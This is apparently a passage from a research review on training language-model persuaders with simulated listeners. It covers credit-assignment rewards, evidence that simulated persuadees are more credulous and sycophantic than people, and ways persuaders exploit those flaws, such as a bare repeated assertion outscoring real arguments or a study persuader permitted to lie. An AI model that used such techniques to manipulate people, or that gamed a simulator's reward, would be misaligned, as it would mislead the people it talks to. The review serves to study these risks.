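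They trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 2,700 claims from four collections of debates and arguments, with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver. Training raised the average gain on that receiver from −0.01 to 0.03 points on the seven-point scale after a single message, and from 0.21 to 0.38 after three rounds. PPO and GRPO gave the same averages, which suggests that the choice of algorithm made little difference here.

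An improvement of 0.17 points is about 3% of the scale's range. The trained persuader did about as well as the untrained Llama-3.3-70B (0.44), a much larger model, but worse than GPT-4o (0.62) and far worse than DeepSeek-R1 (1.27).

### A persuadee with a hidden profile

Liu and colleagues also try to identify which message deserves credit for the opinion shift. Their method, PROBE-RPO, trains on whole conversations and measures the persuadee's state of mind after every exchange.

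The conversations take place in PersuArena, a collection of scenarios. The persuadee has a hidden profile that includes its motivation, how much it trusts the persuader, and one of four reasons for resisting: a firm belief, a feeling that the proposal threatens its identity, a dislike of being pushed, or conflicting wishes.

In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade Dr Marcus Webb to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. Webb is keeping secret that his unit had two complications linked to the protocol last year and that he fears a change would reopen the review. The officer's strongest argument is that the hospital could lose its accreditation as a trauma centre, but Webb's profile makes him more resistant to any hint of administrative pressure.

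The scenarios are meant to reproduce several findings from psychology, such as that pressure hardens resistance and that trust is easier to lose than to gain. The profile is text in the persuadee's prompt, and the software keeps no running score of trust or irritation, so the model has to work out from the conversation how annoyed Webb should be at each point. Even so, 36% of exchanges with an untrained persuader left the persuadee less favourable than before.

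### Reading the persuadee's belief after each message

After each reply, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the persuadee three yes-or-no questions there: whether the persuader has understood its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the persuadee is more open to the proposal than before. For each question, Liu and colleagues subtract the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", which gives a score between −1 and +1. The software then discards the copy, so neither side sees the questions in the real conversation.

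If $B_t$ is the average of the three scores after exchange $t$, the reward for that exchange is

$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

One of the three questions is about the proposal and the other two are about the persuadee's opinion of the persuader, so this reward is broader than opinion shift.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a lab manager tries to persuade the head of the lab to replicate a result before submitting a paper. The head of the lab dislikes pressure of any kind. The persuader first asks what lies behind the concern, and the reward is zero. Its second message earns 0.01. The third proposes a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and the scores change as follows:

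| Question | Before the plan | After the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Understands my worries | −0.98 | +0.99 |
| Is persuasive | −1.00 | −0.64 |
| More open than before | −0.96 | +1.00 |

The average rises by 1.43, so the reward is about 0.72. The persuader then leaves the decision to the persuadee ("you set the terms"), which adds another 0.24 to the reward as the persuadee comes to find it persuasive.

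Under ToMAP's rule, the opening question would have earned nothing, even if it made the plan possible. PROBE-RPO instead credits each message with its own reward plus the rewards for all later exchanges. The rewards in this conversation add up to 1.00, so the opening question would get 1.00 and the fourth message only 0.27 (before weighting and subtracting an average). This can give early messages too much credit, since a useless opening would get the same amount if the rest of the conversation went equally well. PROBE-RPO relies on the comparison with other rollouts to identify which openings help.

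The rewards for a whole conversation always add up to half the difference between the listener's final and initial beliefs, so a persuader can't get more reward by dragging the conversation out, or by lowering the listener's belief and then raising it again.

### Keeping the conversation's outcome in view

A persuader trained only on these rewards could make the listener feel understood without asking for a decision, so Liu and colleagues add a reward for the outcome. Acceptance earns 3 points and conditional acceptance earns 1, while an undecided ending loses 1 and a rejection loses 3. A separate model adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on the persuader's strategy, including whether it asked about the listener's concerns before arguing.

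GRPO compares these totals within groups of four conversations, and the belief rewards have a weight of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the persuader learns only from the totals awarded at the end, and it learned nothing from 21% of groups because all four conversations had earned the same total. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the totals were equal in 10% of groups, but the belief rewards still distinguished between the conversations in most of those.

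Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on 120 new scenarios with the same persuadee model, Qwen3-14B.

| Persuader | Accepted | Conditionally accepted | Undecided | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Outcome reward only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Outcome and strategy rewards | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Belief rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
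| PROBE-RPO (all three) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

The belief rewards raised full acceptance by 16.7 percentage points over the best version without them. The extra acceptances came from conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided, and rejections rose too. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be luck. The researchers also picked the best of several saved versions using the same 120 scenarios, which slightly inflates the results. But another saved version of PROBE-RPO reached 50.8%, so that choice doesn't explain the lead.

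Some of the improvement may also come from following instructions. Every persuader gets a prompt that includes the value of each outcome and advice to ask about concerns before arguing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that success partly measures how well a model follows this advice.

Giving the belief rewards more weight made the persuader worse. With their weight $\lambda$ at 1, the best saved version raised the persuadee's final belief to +0.67, the same as PROBE-RPO with $\lambda$ at 0.5, but it won full acceptance in only 30% of scenarios, fewer than the best version with no belief rewards.

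An analysis of individual messages suggests why. Messages that spelled out who would do what, and by when, were associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance. But of the thirteen kinds of move the researchers examined, this one had the least favorable association with the belief reward. Questions about the listener's concerns had the most favorable association with that reward, but no reliable link to acceptance.

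On the training conversations, acceptance peaked at 58% with $\lambda$ at 1 and at 52% with $\lambda$ at 0.5, so a developer who relied on those figures would have missed the problem and wrongly chosen the persuader with $\lambda$ at 1.

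## How far simulated persuadees move compared with people

To measure how credulous simulated persuadees are, researchers have to give them and people the same messages and questions. The few researchers who have done this disagree about how much further simulated persuadees move than people do.

### One chatbot and three audiences

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested a chatbot that encourages people to protect the environment, especially by using less single-use plastic. They recruited 1,200 American adults and created two simulated audiences of the same size. They based each member of the first audience on a real participant's data, and used a program to generate personas for the second, with invented names, jobs, hobbies and views on climate change.

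Everyone answered the same questionnaire before and after either reading a fixed text or exchanging up to five rounds of messages with a chatbot. The standard chatbot followed a set strategy, such as asking participants to picture their future selves or appealing to their morals. A personalised version first asked about their lives and opinions. Doudkin and colleagues discarded careless and incomplete human responses along with their simulated counterparts, which left 1,129 people, 1,129 simulated participants and 1,200 synthetic personas.

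The table shows average shifts after a chat, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | People | Simulated from real data | Synthetic personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | +0.014 | +0.050 | +0.101 |
| Intention to act | +0.007 | +0.107 | +0.187 |
| Sustainable consumption | +0.017 | +0.139 | +0.246 |
| Reported use of plastic | +0.001 | −0.209 | −0.166 |

Doudkin and colleagues call this mismatch the "synthetic persuasion paradox". Using real participant data narrowed the gap but did not close it. On the first three measures, the simulated participants exceeded people by a margin 44% to 59% smaller than the synthetic personas' margin.

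The simulated participants' intentions rose about 16 times as much as people's, but that ratio is a poor guide to other settings. The human shift was close to zero, so a tiny change in it would greatly change the ratio. Earlier studies that Doudkin and colleagues cite found that other chatbots could shift people's beliefs, for instance in conspiracy theories. With a message that does persuade people, the ratio could be much smaller.

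The last row of the table suggests that some of the simulated movement wasn't persuasion. That row covers how much plastic participants had already used, which a short chat can't change, and people's answers stayed the same. The simulated participants' answers fell by 0.21, about twice as much as their intentions rose. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models were giving socially desirable answers. If so, this bias probably inflated the simulated changes in the other rows too, since a model that has just read a pro-environmental conversation may give greener answers to any question that follows.

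Doudkin and colleagues had also used simulation to choose the chatbot's strategies. They compared seven in 15,000 simulated interactions and kept the four that worked best. When they tried those four on people, they found only two statistically significant effects of note, both small. Picking four of seven strategies is mild optimisation compared with training, which selects from thousands of messages the ones that move the simulated listener.

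### When the simulation starts from a real opinion

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* found a much smaller excess. Its British participants read Reddit comments about a universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs. Six models then played each participant, given that person's traits and actual starting opinion, and read the same comments. The six included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all newer than the models researchers have used as persuadees when training persuaders.

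For five of the six models, the average final opinion did not differ significantly from the participants' own. But the average is a poor measure of credulity, because some participants read comments that mostly favoured the statement, while others read comments that mostly opposed it. A model that overreacted to both would finish too high in one group and too low in the other, and the errors would cancel out. When the researchers split the results by topic and by set of comments, they found differences that had cancelled out in the overall average.

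Ignoring direction, the models' opinions shifted slightly more than people's on average. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A persuader trained on them would therefore receive small rewards for arguments that would have left many people's opinions unchanged.

This excess may have been so much smaller than the one Doudkin and colleagues found because participants in this experiment read comments written for someone else and had no persuader to answer. The topic may also matter, since penalty shoot-outs, unlike plastic waste, have no obviously virtuous side. The two experiments used different models too, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

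The favourable result also depends on giving the models people's real starting opinions, which persuader training usually lacks. When the models had to infer starting opinions from the personas alone, they got both the starting and final opinions wrong. Wei and colleagues' jurors and Han and colleagues' Bob, for example, don't correspond to real people whose starting opinions the researchers could have copied.

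### Replies that changed real minds

In both of these experiments, people reported their opinions because a researcher asked. On the ChangeMyView forum, posters volunteer this by awarding a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) paired 3,016 replies that earned a delta with replies to the same post that didn't. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

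The models' judgments agreed only slightly with those of the real posters, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had persuaded people, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of all the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. Four models, including GPT-5.5, accepted more replies than people did, three accepted fewer, and one was close to the human rate.

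On this count, credulity isn't universal. But the researchers fixed the human rate at 50% by pairing the replies, and most arguments succeed less often than that. Even GLM-4.7, the most resistant model, accepted 27% of the replies that had failed with the real poster. Suppose that only 5 of 100 replies would change a person's mind. At the same error rates, GLM-4.7 would accept about 27 of them, more than five times too many. A model can therefore look stubborn in a balanced test and still be a soft audience for ordinary arguments. (This probably overstates the problem a little, since a poster may withhold a delta from a reply that they never read.)

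### Customers who did not buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) used conversations in which real money was at stake, whereas answering a questionnaire or awarding a delta costs nothing. An AI sales agent tried to sell parents a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

Chen stopped real conversations between parents and a sales agent at three points and gave a model the parent's profile and everything written so far. The model then wrote the parent's next message. A second model rated both this message and the real one on a five-stage scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The simulated parents never got as far as buying or refusing, so willingness to buy is a model's rating of a single message. However, the real and simulated messages answer the same sales agent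 at the same point in the conversation.

Across 374 conversations, the simulated messages for parents who eventually paid were on average 0.09 stages closer to a purchase than the real ones. For parents who didn't pay, they were 0.40 stages closer. Among these non-buyers, 13.5% of the simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones, and 40.1% showed the parent considering a purchase, compared with 21.9%. The share showing a decision to buy was 4.3% for both. In one conversation, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

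Simulated parents overstated their interest most after the agent made a sales pitch, when they considered a purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real parents. After a neutral question, the two rates were almost equal. A persuader trained on these simulated parents would therefore be rewarded far too much for pitching.

Chen concludes that simulators fail with the people whose willingness declines, and that a better prompt won't solve the problem. In a further test, the prompt told the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The average error across all parents went from +0.24 stages to −0.04. But the model still made non-buyers too keen (+0.10) and now made buyers too reluctant (−0.19), so the gap between the groups was nearly as wide as before.

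Even a perfect simulator would show such a gap. Two parents might have identical conversations until one writes "busy" and never pays, while the other asks about the price and later pays. The simulator is given the same conversation in both cases, with nothing to indicate which parent it is playing. If it produces each reply half the time, it will appear too interested compared with the parent who left and too reluctant compared with the one who paid.

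The errors under the second prompt look much like this. Weighted by the 28% of parents who paid in the full set of conversations, they average only about 0.02 stages. The problem that Chen considers unsolved may therefore result mostly from sorting parents by what they did later. That sorting doesn't explain the overall excess of 0.24 stages under the ordinary prompt, which also appeared when Chen used a DeepSeek model to play the parents and when a DeepSeek model did the rating.

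In another respect, the study may make the simulators look more realistic than they are. It compares only messages that parents sent, so it misses the point at which a parent stopped answering. Despite the title, it doesn't measure how often customers walk away. The data also come from one service in one country, where parents may prefer an indirect refusal to a plain one.

### Giving up correct answers

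With questions of fact, researchers can at least tell when a shift goes in the wrong direction. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used a procedure they call DuET-PD to give nine models multiple-choice questions from a difficult academic test and a safety test. If a model answered correctly, it then received three messages arguing for a wrong answer, and if it answered incorrectly, the messages argued for the right one.

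GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the academic questions correctly at first and 27.32% after three misleading messages, so it kept about 49% of its initially correct answers. The 27.32% is a share of all the questions, although Tan and colleagues describe it as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct answer.

Smaller models changed their answers far more often. Llama-3.1-8B, which Cheng and You used as their persuadee, gave up 97% of its correct answers, and Qwen2.5-7B, which Han and colleagues used, gave up 90%. They accepted corrections 99% and 98% of the time, respectively, so whether the message was true made little difference.

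Qwen2.5-7B was much harder to move in Han and colleagues' debates, where it was instructed to answer the other side's arguments, than in DuET-PD, where someone simply tells the model that its answer is wrong. A model's tendency to drop a fact under pressure therefore doesn't predict how far its opinion will shift when it plays a listener.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* used easier yes-or-no questions, all of which GPT-4o could answer with at least 95% confidence. It tested six models with up to four rounds of misleading persuasion on general facts, medicine and hate speech. Llama 3.2-3B kept its answer throughout on an average of 3.5% of questions, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message. GPT-4o-mini kept its answer on 72%.

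Both studies show that models are gullible, but neither tested the same messages on people, so they don't show that models are more gullible than people. Someone who had half guessed the answer to a hard exam question might also give it up if a confident stranger insisted three times and cited evidence. Even GPT-4o got little more than half of the academic questions right, so models probably had little confidence in many of their correct answers. Both studies also used models from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the newer models in the comparisons with people.

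### Models and topics that resist

Some models are much harder to persuade than others. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, cite earlier research in which larger models, and those built to reason before answering, were less easily persuaded. GPT-4o fits that pattern in DuET-PD, where it resisted persuasion better than the smaller models. It was also somewhat less open to good arguments, accepting 85% of corrections on the academic questions.

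Larger or newer models aren't always harder to persuade. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Qwen 2.5-7B resisted persuasion on 49% of questions and the 72-billion-parameter version on only 33%. Tan and colleagues tested three pairs of successive open models, and in each pair the newer one gave up more of its correct answers. On the safety questions, the share rose from 81% for Llama-3-8B to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B.

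The topic can matter as much as the model. GPT-4o gave up 51% of its correct answers on the academic test but only 12% on the safety test, where it also accepted only 26% of corrections. Developers train models to resist persuasion on safety, which apparently makes them resist correction as well. GPT-4o-mini resisted persuasion on 88% of the hate-speech questions but only 43% of the medical ones.

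Topics like these create the opposite problem for training, because a persuader learns nothing from a persuadee that never changes its position. A persuader trained on a mixture of topics may therefore learn mostly from the ones on which its persuadee is easily persuaded.

### Possible causes of credulity

The most common explanation for simulated persuadees' credulity is sycophancy from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and give answers that users like. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a helpful assistant tends to be positive and subservient, which makes it a worse stand-in for a person. They suggest that sycophancy may explain why GPT-4 was more trusting than people in an earlier experiment, and why, unlike people, it became more trusting when told to be.

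Models may drift towards the views of whoever they are talking to without anyone noticing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants who discussed their opinions with a chatbot thought the gap between their views and the chatbot's had closed a little, but the measured change was much larger. Someone who reads a simulated conversation and finds it natural could miss the same drift.

None of this evidence isolates instruction tuning as the cause. Chen also attributes the simulated parents' excess interest to instruction tuning, but infers this from the pattern of errors. Newer open models are increasingly easy to persuade, which is consistent with this explanation, but successive versions of a model differ in many other ways. The cleanest test would use the same model as a persuadee before and after instruction tuning.

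Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a model's role more directly by repeating their forum experiment with the models as outside observers, who judged whether a reply would change the poster's mind. All eight models were more resistant than when they had played the poster. The models and the text were the same, so at least part of the readiness to agree comes from playing the person being persuaded. Sycophancy would explain this, since an observer has nobody in the conversation to please. But the observer's question may also just cue the model to account for how seldom people change their minds.

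Models seem to contain a good deal of information about how people respond. Anthis and colleagues cite a test on 70 experiments in which GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. A model could achieve this and still exaggerate every effect, but the result suggests that a lack of such information isn't the main reason simulated listeners are too easily persuaded.

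Helpfulness might also affect what the model assumes its role requires. A model that plays a customer may assume that the conversation should continue. Chen's second prompt supports this idea, because giving the model permission to be uninterested removed the average excess. A prompt did much less with factual questions. When Tan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to be cautious and critical, the share of correct academic answers that it gave up fell only from 97% to 95%. Further training on examples of resistance reduced that share to 7%, but the model then accepted only 14% of corrections.

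Another possible cause is that a simulated persuadee's opinions exist only in its prompt. People in Doudkin and colleagues' experiment gave almost the same answers on the second questionnaire as on the first. Those answers presumably reflected years of habit, whereas a persona supplies only the answers. The evidence that this matters is fairly good, since simulations based on real participants moved less than those based on invented ones. Prompts can also change how firmly a model holds a belief. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, prompts about the model's self-esteem lowered GPT-4o-mini's resistance on general facts from 84% to 65%.

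None of these experiments tested whether a lack of stakes or memory makes simulated listeners easier to persuade. A real parent who agrees to the matchmaking service has to pay for it, and a person who promises to use less plastic may remember breaking the same promise last year. Researchers could add a personal history to the prompt and see whether the listener becomes harder to persuade, but the model would face no real consequences for agreeing, even if the prompt described them.

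## Whether the same arguments move simulated persuadees and people

A credulous simulated persuadee can still be useful for training, as long as it exaggerates the effect of every argument in the same way. Training compares arguments with one another, so if the arguments that move the simulated persuadee most would also move people most, the persuader learns which arguments to prefer, even though the simulated shifts are far too large.

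### When exaggeration is harmless

Suppose that an argument that shifts people's opinions by $h$ shifts the simulated persuadee's opinion by

$$s = a h + b$$

where $a$ is positive and both constants are the same for every argument. A persuadee with $a = 5$ and $b = 0.05$ would be very credulous. But when GRPO standardises the shifts within a group, subtracting the average removes $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$:

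$$\frac{(a h_i + b) - (a\bar h + b)}{a\,\sigma_h} = \frac{h_i - \bar h}{\sigma_h}$$

The update is therefore exactly the one that human listeners would have produced.

The table gives an example with three arguments for closing a high street to cars. All the numbers are invented. Each cell shows the opinion shift, followed by its GRPO score in brackets.

| Argument | People | Credulous persuadee | Misordered persuadee |
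|---|---|---|---|
| Sales figures from a town that tried it | 0.06 (+1.14) | 0.35 (+1.14) | 0.01 (−1.30) |
| A shopkeeper's story | 0.04 (+0.16) | 0.25 (+0.16) | 0.04 (+0.16) |
| "Trust me, I'm a traffic engineer" | 0.01 (−1.30) | 0.10 (−1.30) | 0.06 (+1.14) |

The credulous persuadee shifts about six times as far as people do, but a persuader trained on it still learns to use the sales figures. The misordered persuadee shifts exactly as far as people on average, so comparing average shifts would not reveal a problem, but a persuader trained on it learns to claim expertise.

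Exaggeration can still have side effects. Han and colleagues' training includes a KL penalty, so with an exaggerating persuadee it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[a h + b] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = a\Big(\mathbb{E}[h] - \frac{\beta}{a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big) + b$$

Whatever maximises the part in large brackets also maximises the whole, so this amounts to training on people with a weaker penalty, $\beta/a$. If $a$ is 5, Han and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.001 acts like 0.0002. The persuader then has more freedom to drift into strange language, to which a simulated persuadee may be least likely to react as people would. (In its usual form, GRPO standardises the reward before the penalty comes in, so $a$ makes no difference there.)

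A different problem is that strong arguments can tie when they push the persuadee's agreement to the end of the scale. Suppose that $a$ is 16, roughly the ratio that Doudkin and colleagues found for intentions to act, and that the persuadee's agreement can rise by at most 0.5. Without that limit, arguments that would shift people by 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 would shift the persuadee by 0.16, 0.32, 0.64 and 0.96, but the two best arguments both stop at 0.5. If every attempt in a group ties this way, the model learns nothing from the group, but it isn't rewarded for the wrong argument.

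If simulated persuadees exaggerate the effect of some arguments more than others, the wrong argument can win. For example, if a model raised its rating by an extra 0.2 whenever a message told it to update its belief, a weak argument with that instruction could beat a strong one without it. So whether simulated persuadees and people rank arguments in the same order matters more than whether they change their ratings by the same amount.

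### Asking people after every message

Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions only at the start and end. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore and colleagues also measured them after each message, using PersuasionTrace, a web platform they built for this. They analysed 255 conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade people in the United States.

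Each participant first rated a proposition from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the proposition if the rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. Its messages were limited to 300 characters, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Participants' opinions shifted more than those of a control group that discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats, though the control group had only nine people.

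To look for patterns over time, Moore and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 84 conversations about the proposition "Social media are making people stupid" into two groups. In one group of 44, opinions hardly moved, with an average shift of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other 40 conversations, the average shift was 0.44. Most of that movement came early, and people then drifted part of the way back.

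The split doesn't show that there are two kinds of people, because an algorithm that has to find two groups will always find two, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. The partial retreat is more useful to know about, because a persuader trained only on very short conversations might be rewarded for the early jump in conversations that end before the retreat.

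Moore and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 score each of the persuader's messages for appeals to facts and reasoning (logos), to emotion (pathos), and to the speaker's credibility or authority (ethos). One of their examples of ethos begins "an ER doctor told me".

In the 32 standard conversations, people's opinions moved less when GPT-5 relied more on authority. A one-standard-deviation increase in the authority score was associated with a shift about 10 points smaller on the 100-point scale, after adjustment for the other appeals and the starting opinion. Neither logic nor emotion was clearly associated with the shift. The authority result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), but Moore and colleagues found the same negative association in 750 debates from an earlier study by Salvi and colleagues, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

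The association may have arisen because GPT-5, which received its partner's replies, appealed to authority when its arguments were failing, and not because such appeals put people off. An experiment that assigned appeals at random could settle this. If appeals to authority do put people off, training on a simulated persuadee that is easily swayed by credentials would teach a persuader to use an appeal that makes it less persuasive to people.

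### A persuadee with a network of beliefs

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated persuadee that keeps its opinions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected beliefs with a probability for each, and doesn't choose its own rating. The network for the social-media proposition includes the belief that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens attention spans, which makes the proposition more plausible. It also includes the belief that digital literacy programmes offset the harm, which should make the proposition less plausible.

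To build each network, one language model proposed four beliefs that might explain why people accept or reject the proposition and drew arrows between them. A second model estimated how likely a randomly selected American adult would be to give each possible combination of true and false answers. Moore and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much each belief affects the others, and removed beliefs that had no path to the proposition. They built 27 networks this way. The connections are therefore a model's guess about how people's beliefs fit together, and the researchers did not measure them in people.

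Each simulated persuadee starts with a chosen level of agreement and responds to only one kind of appeal: logic, emotion or authority. A language model (GPT-5.4-mini) breaks each of the persuader's messages into at most five claims. For each claim, the model records which beliefs it concerns, whether it helps the persuader's case, and how far it relies on each kind of appeal.

Ordinary arithmetic then updates the beliefs. If a claim supports a belief that helps the persuader, the odds of that belief are multiplied by

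$$1 + \frac{\phi}{3}\, r\, u$$

Here $r$ is the claim's relevance to the belief and $u$ is how strongly it supports the persuader's case, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim's force, $\phi$, is greater when it uses the kind of appeal the persuadee responds to.

Suppose a logical persuadee gives the attention-span belief a probability of 0.5 and reads a claim with a force of 0.9, a relevance of 0.9 and a support strength of 0.8. The formula gives 1.216, which raises the belief's probability to about 0.55. Agreement with the proposition rises less, from 0.50 to just under 0.52, if the proposition has a 66% chance of being true when the belief is true and a 34% chance when it is false.

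After the update, GPT-5.4-mini receives the new probabilities and writes a reply to match. An ordinary simulated persuadee can report any rating, including one that pleases the persuader. In the network persuadee, sycophancy can affect the wording of the reply but can't directly change the rating. It could still affect the rating indirectly, because a language model judges how relevant and forceful each claim is. A persuader in training might learn to write claims that this model overrates.

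Moore and colleagues compared the network persuadee with a plain persuadee and an informed one. The plain persuadee is a language model that replies to the persuader and states its own agreement. The informed persuadee does the same, but its prompt also describes the related beliefs in the network. The table gives the results of five comparisons, with human figures where available.

| Measure | People | Network | Plain | Informed |
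|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Extra movement under a naive persuader | – | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | – | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Naive persuader's rank among six | – | 6th | 2nd | 1st |
| Error in reproducing people's opinions | 0.1507 | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 |

### Repeating the claim without an argument

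The naive persuader sends the same sentence every turn. It writes "This proposition is true" when supporting the proposition, or "This proposition is false" when opposing it, and repeats the proposition. Moore and colleagues compared how far each simulated persuadee moved in response to this sentence and to GPT-5's arguments. The plain persuadee moved 0.076 further for the naive persuader than for GPT-5, and the informed persuadee moved 0.098 further. The network persuadee moved 0.069 less for the naive persuader.

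These figures count movement in either direction, so they may include confusion as well as gullibility. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the plain persuadee's agreement rose from 0.03 to 0.92 under the naive persuader, while GPT-5 left it at 0.03. Moore and colleagues label the stance in this case as "opposes". If they mean the persuader's stance, the persuadee moved away from the persuader's position. It may have rated its agreement with the sentence "This proposition is false" rather than with the proposition itself.

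That kind of confusion can't explain the ranking of persuaders, which counts only movement in the persuader's direction. The ranking compared the naive persuader with five capable language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each persuader had 405 conversations with every type of persuadee. The naive persuader came second with the plain persuadee and first with the informed one. In those settings, a training method that rewarded opinion shift would favour repeating the claim over most of the arguments that leading models produced.

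The plain persuadee's prompt may have made this worse. It instructs the model to reply "as the target participant" and report its agreement, but gives it no reason to resist and no instruction to raise objections. Han and colleagues' persuadee, which is prompted to point out fallacies, might do better against the naive persuader, but Moore and colleagues did not test it.

The naive persuader came last on the network persuadee, but the design of the network nearly guarantees this. A bare assertion contains no reasoning, emotion or authority, so it should have almost no effect on the update. Moore and colleagues also instruct the model to return an empty list if a message contains no arguments. The result confirms that the network works as intended, but not that it would rank five persuaders that all make real arguments as people would.

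All of the people in Moore and colleagues' study talked to GPT-5, and nobody tested the naive persuader on people. It seems safe to assume that most people would find it less persuasive than GPT-5, and a simulated persuadee that doesn't is probably unsuitable for training. It is harder to guess how people would rank the other five persuaders. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive with the network persuadee than with the two ordinary ones, and only an experiment with people could show which result is right.

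### How human the network persuadee is

The network persuadee scored 81.3 for human-likeness, slightly above real people. GPT-5.4 assigned the scores after reading conversations together with the changes in belief, so they measure how well a persuadee fits a language model's idea of people. A related model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the network persuadee's replies, and GPT-5.4 may have given that style higher scores. Moore and colleagues also report scoring 50 human conversations from a group that, according to their own table, contained only 32.

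The error measure compares the simulated persuadees' opinions with people's. Moore and colleagues used the 84 conversations about social media, in which people had also rated the related beliefs. They started each simulated persuadee from a participant's beliefs, reran the conversation three times and compared the final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar positions.

On this measure, the network's advantage over the plain persuadee was only 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal. All three simulated persuadees also had smaller errors than another person with similar starting beliefs, but this doesn't mean they react more like people than people do. People's reactions vary so much that a cautious guess near the middle will usually be closer to one person's answer than another person's answer would be.

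The plain persuadee was almost as accurate as the network one when GPT-5 was the persuader, yet their results for the naive persuader differed completely. Two persuadees can give similar results for ordinary arguments and still react very differently to unusual messages. Training searches for unusual messages that score well, so a persuadee's accuracy on ordinary arguments is only limited evidence that it will be accurate on the messages training finds.

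The gap between arguing for and against a proposition measures how much easier a persuadee is to move in one direction than the other. When the persuader argued that felons should regain the right to vote, the informed persuadee went from 0.01 to 0.93. When the persuader argued against this, the persuadee started at 0.99 and didn't move. The network's average gap was half that of the plain persuadee. But people may also find one side of a question easier to accept, and a persuadee that moved very little would have a small gap anyway.

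In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl and colleagues made a related comparison that included people. Half of the participants saw the claim that everyone should receive a universal basic income, and half saw the claim that there should be none. Everyone then read comments from the same collection. On a scale from −2 to 2, people's support for a basic income fell by 0.43 with the positive wording and 0.36 with the negative wording, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the same participants, support fell by 0.54 with the positive wording and 0.05 with the negative wording. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar but smaller difference. A persuader trained on these models could get very different rewards for the same argument depending on how the researcher phrased the claim.

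Another flaw in the network persuadee is that its sensitivity to each kind of appeal is either 1 or 0, so an appeal to authority can help the persuader or do nothing, but it can't backfire. In the human conversations, authority was the only appeal reliably associated with the outcome, and the association was negative. A persuader trained on the network would therefore learn to use authority on some listeners and face no penalty for using it on the others, except for the space the appeal took up.

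### What convinces forum users and models

The eight models in Chen and colleagues' forum experiment disagreed with the real posters on 41% to 46% of replies, but they agreed much more with one another. Even the two least similar models had a kappa of 0.190, while the highest kappa between any model and the posters was 0.178. Replacing one model with another, or averaging several, would therefore leave many of the errors.

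A poster's reaction also depends on things that aren't in the post, such as past experiences or mood that day, so low agreement doesn't prove that models misunderstand persuasion. Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to guess the posters' reactions, so it isn't clear how well anyone could do. Systematic differences, such as a consistent preference for the wrong kind of argument, are more informative because they don't average out over thousands of training conversations the way random disagreement tends to.

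To look for such differences, they measured features of each reply and tested which ones predicted success with people and with models. The table shows odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the feature was associated with greater success and a value below 1 means it was associated with less.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
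| Words that don't appear in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite language, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| Words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

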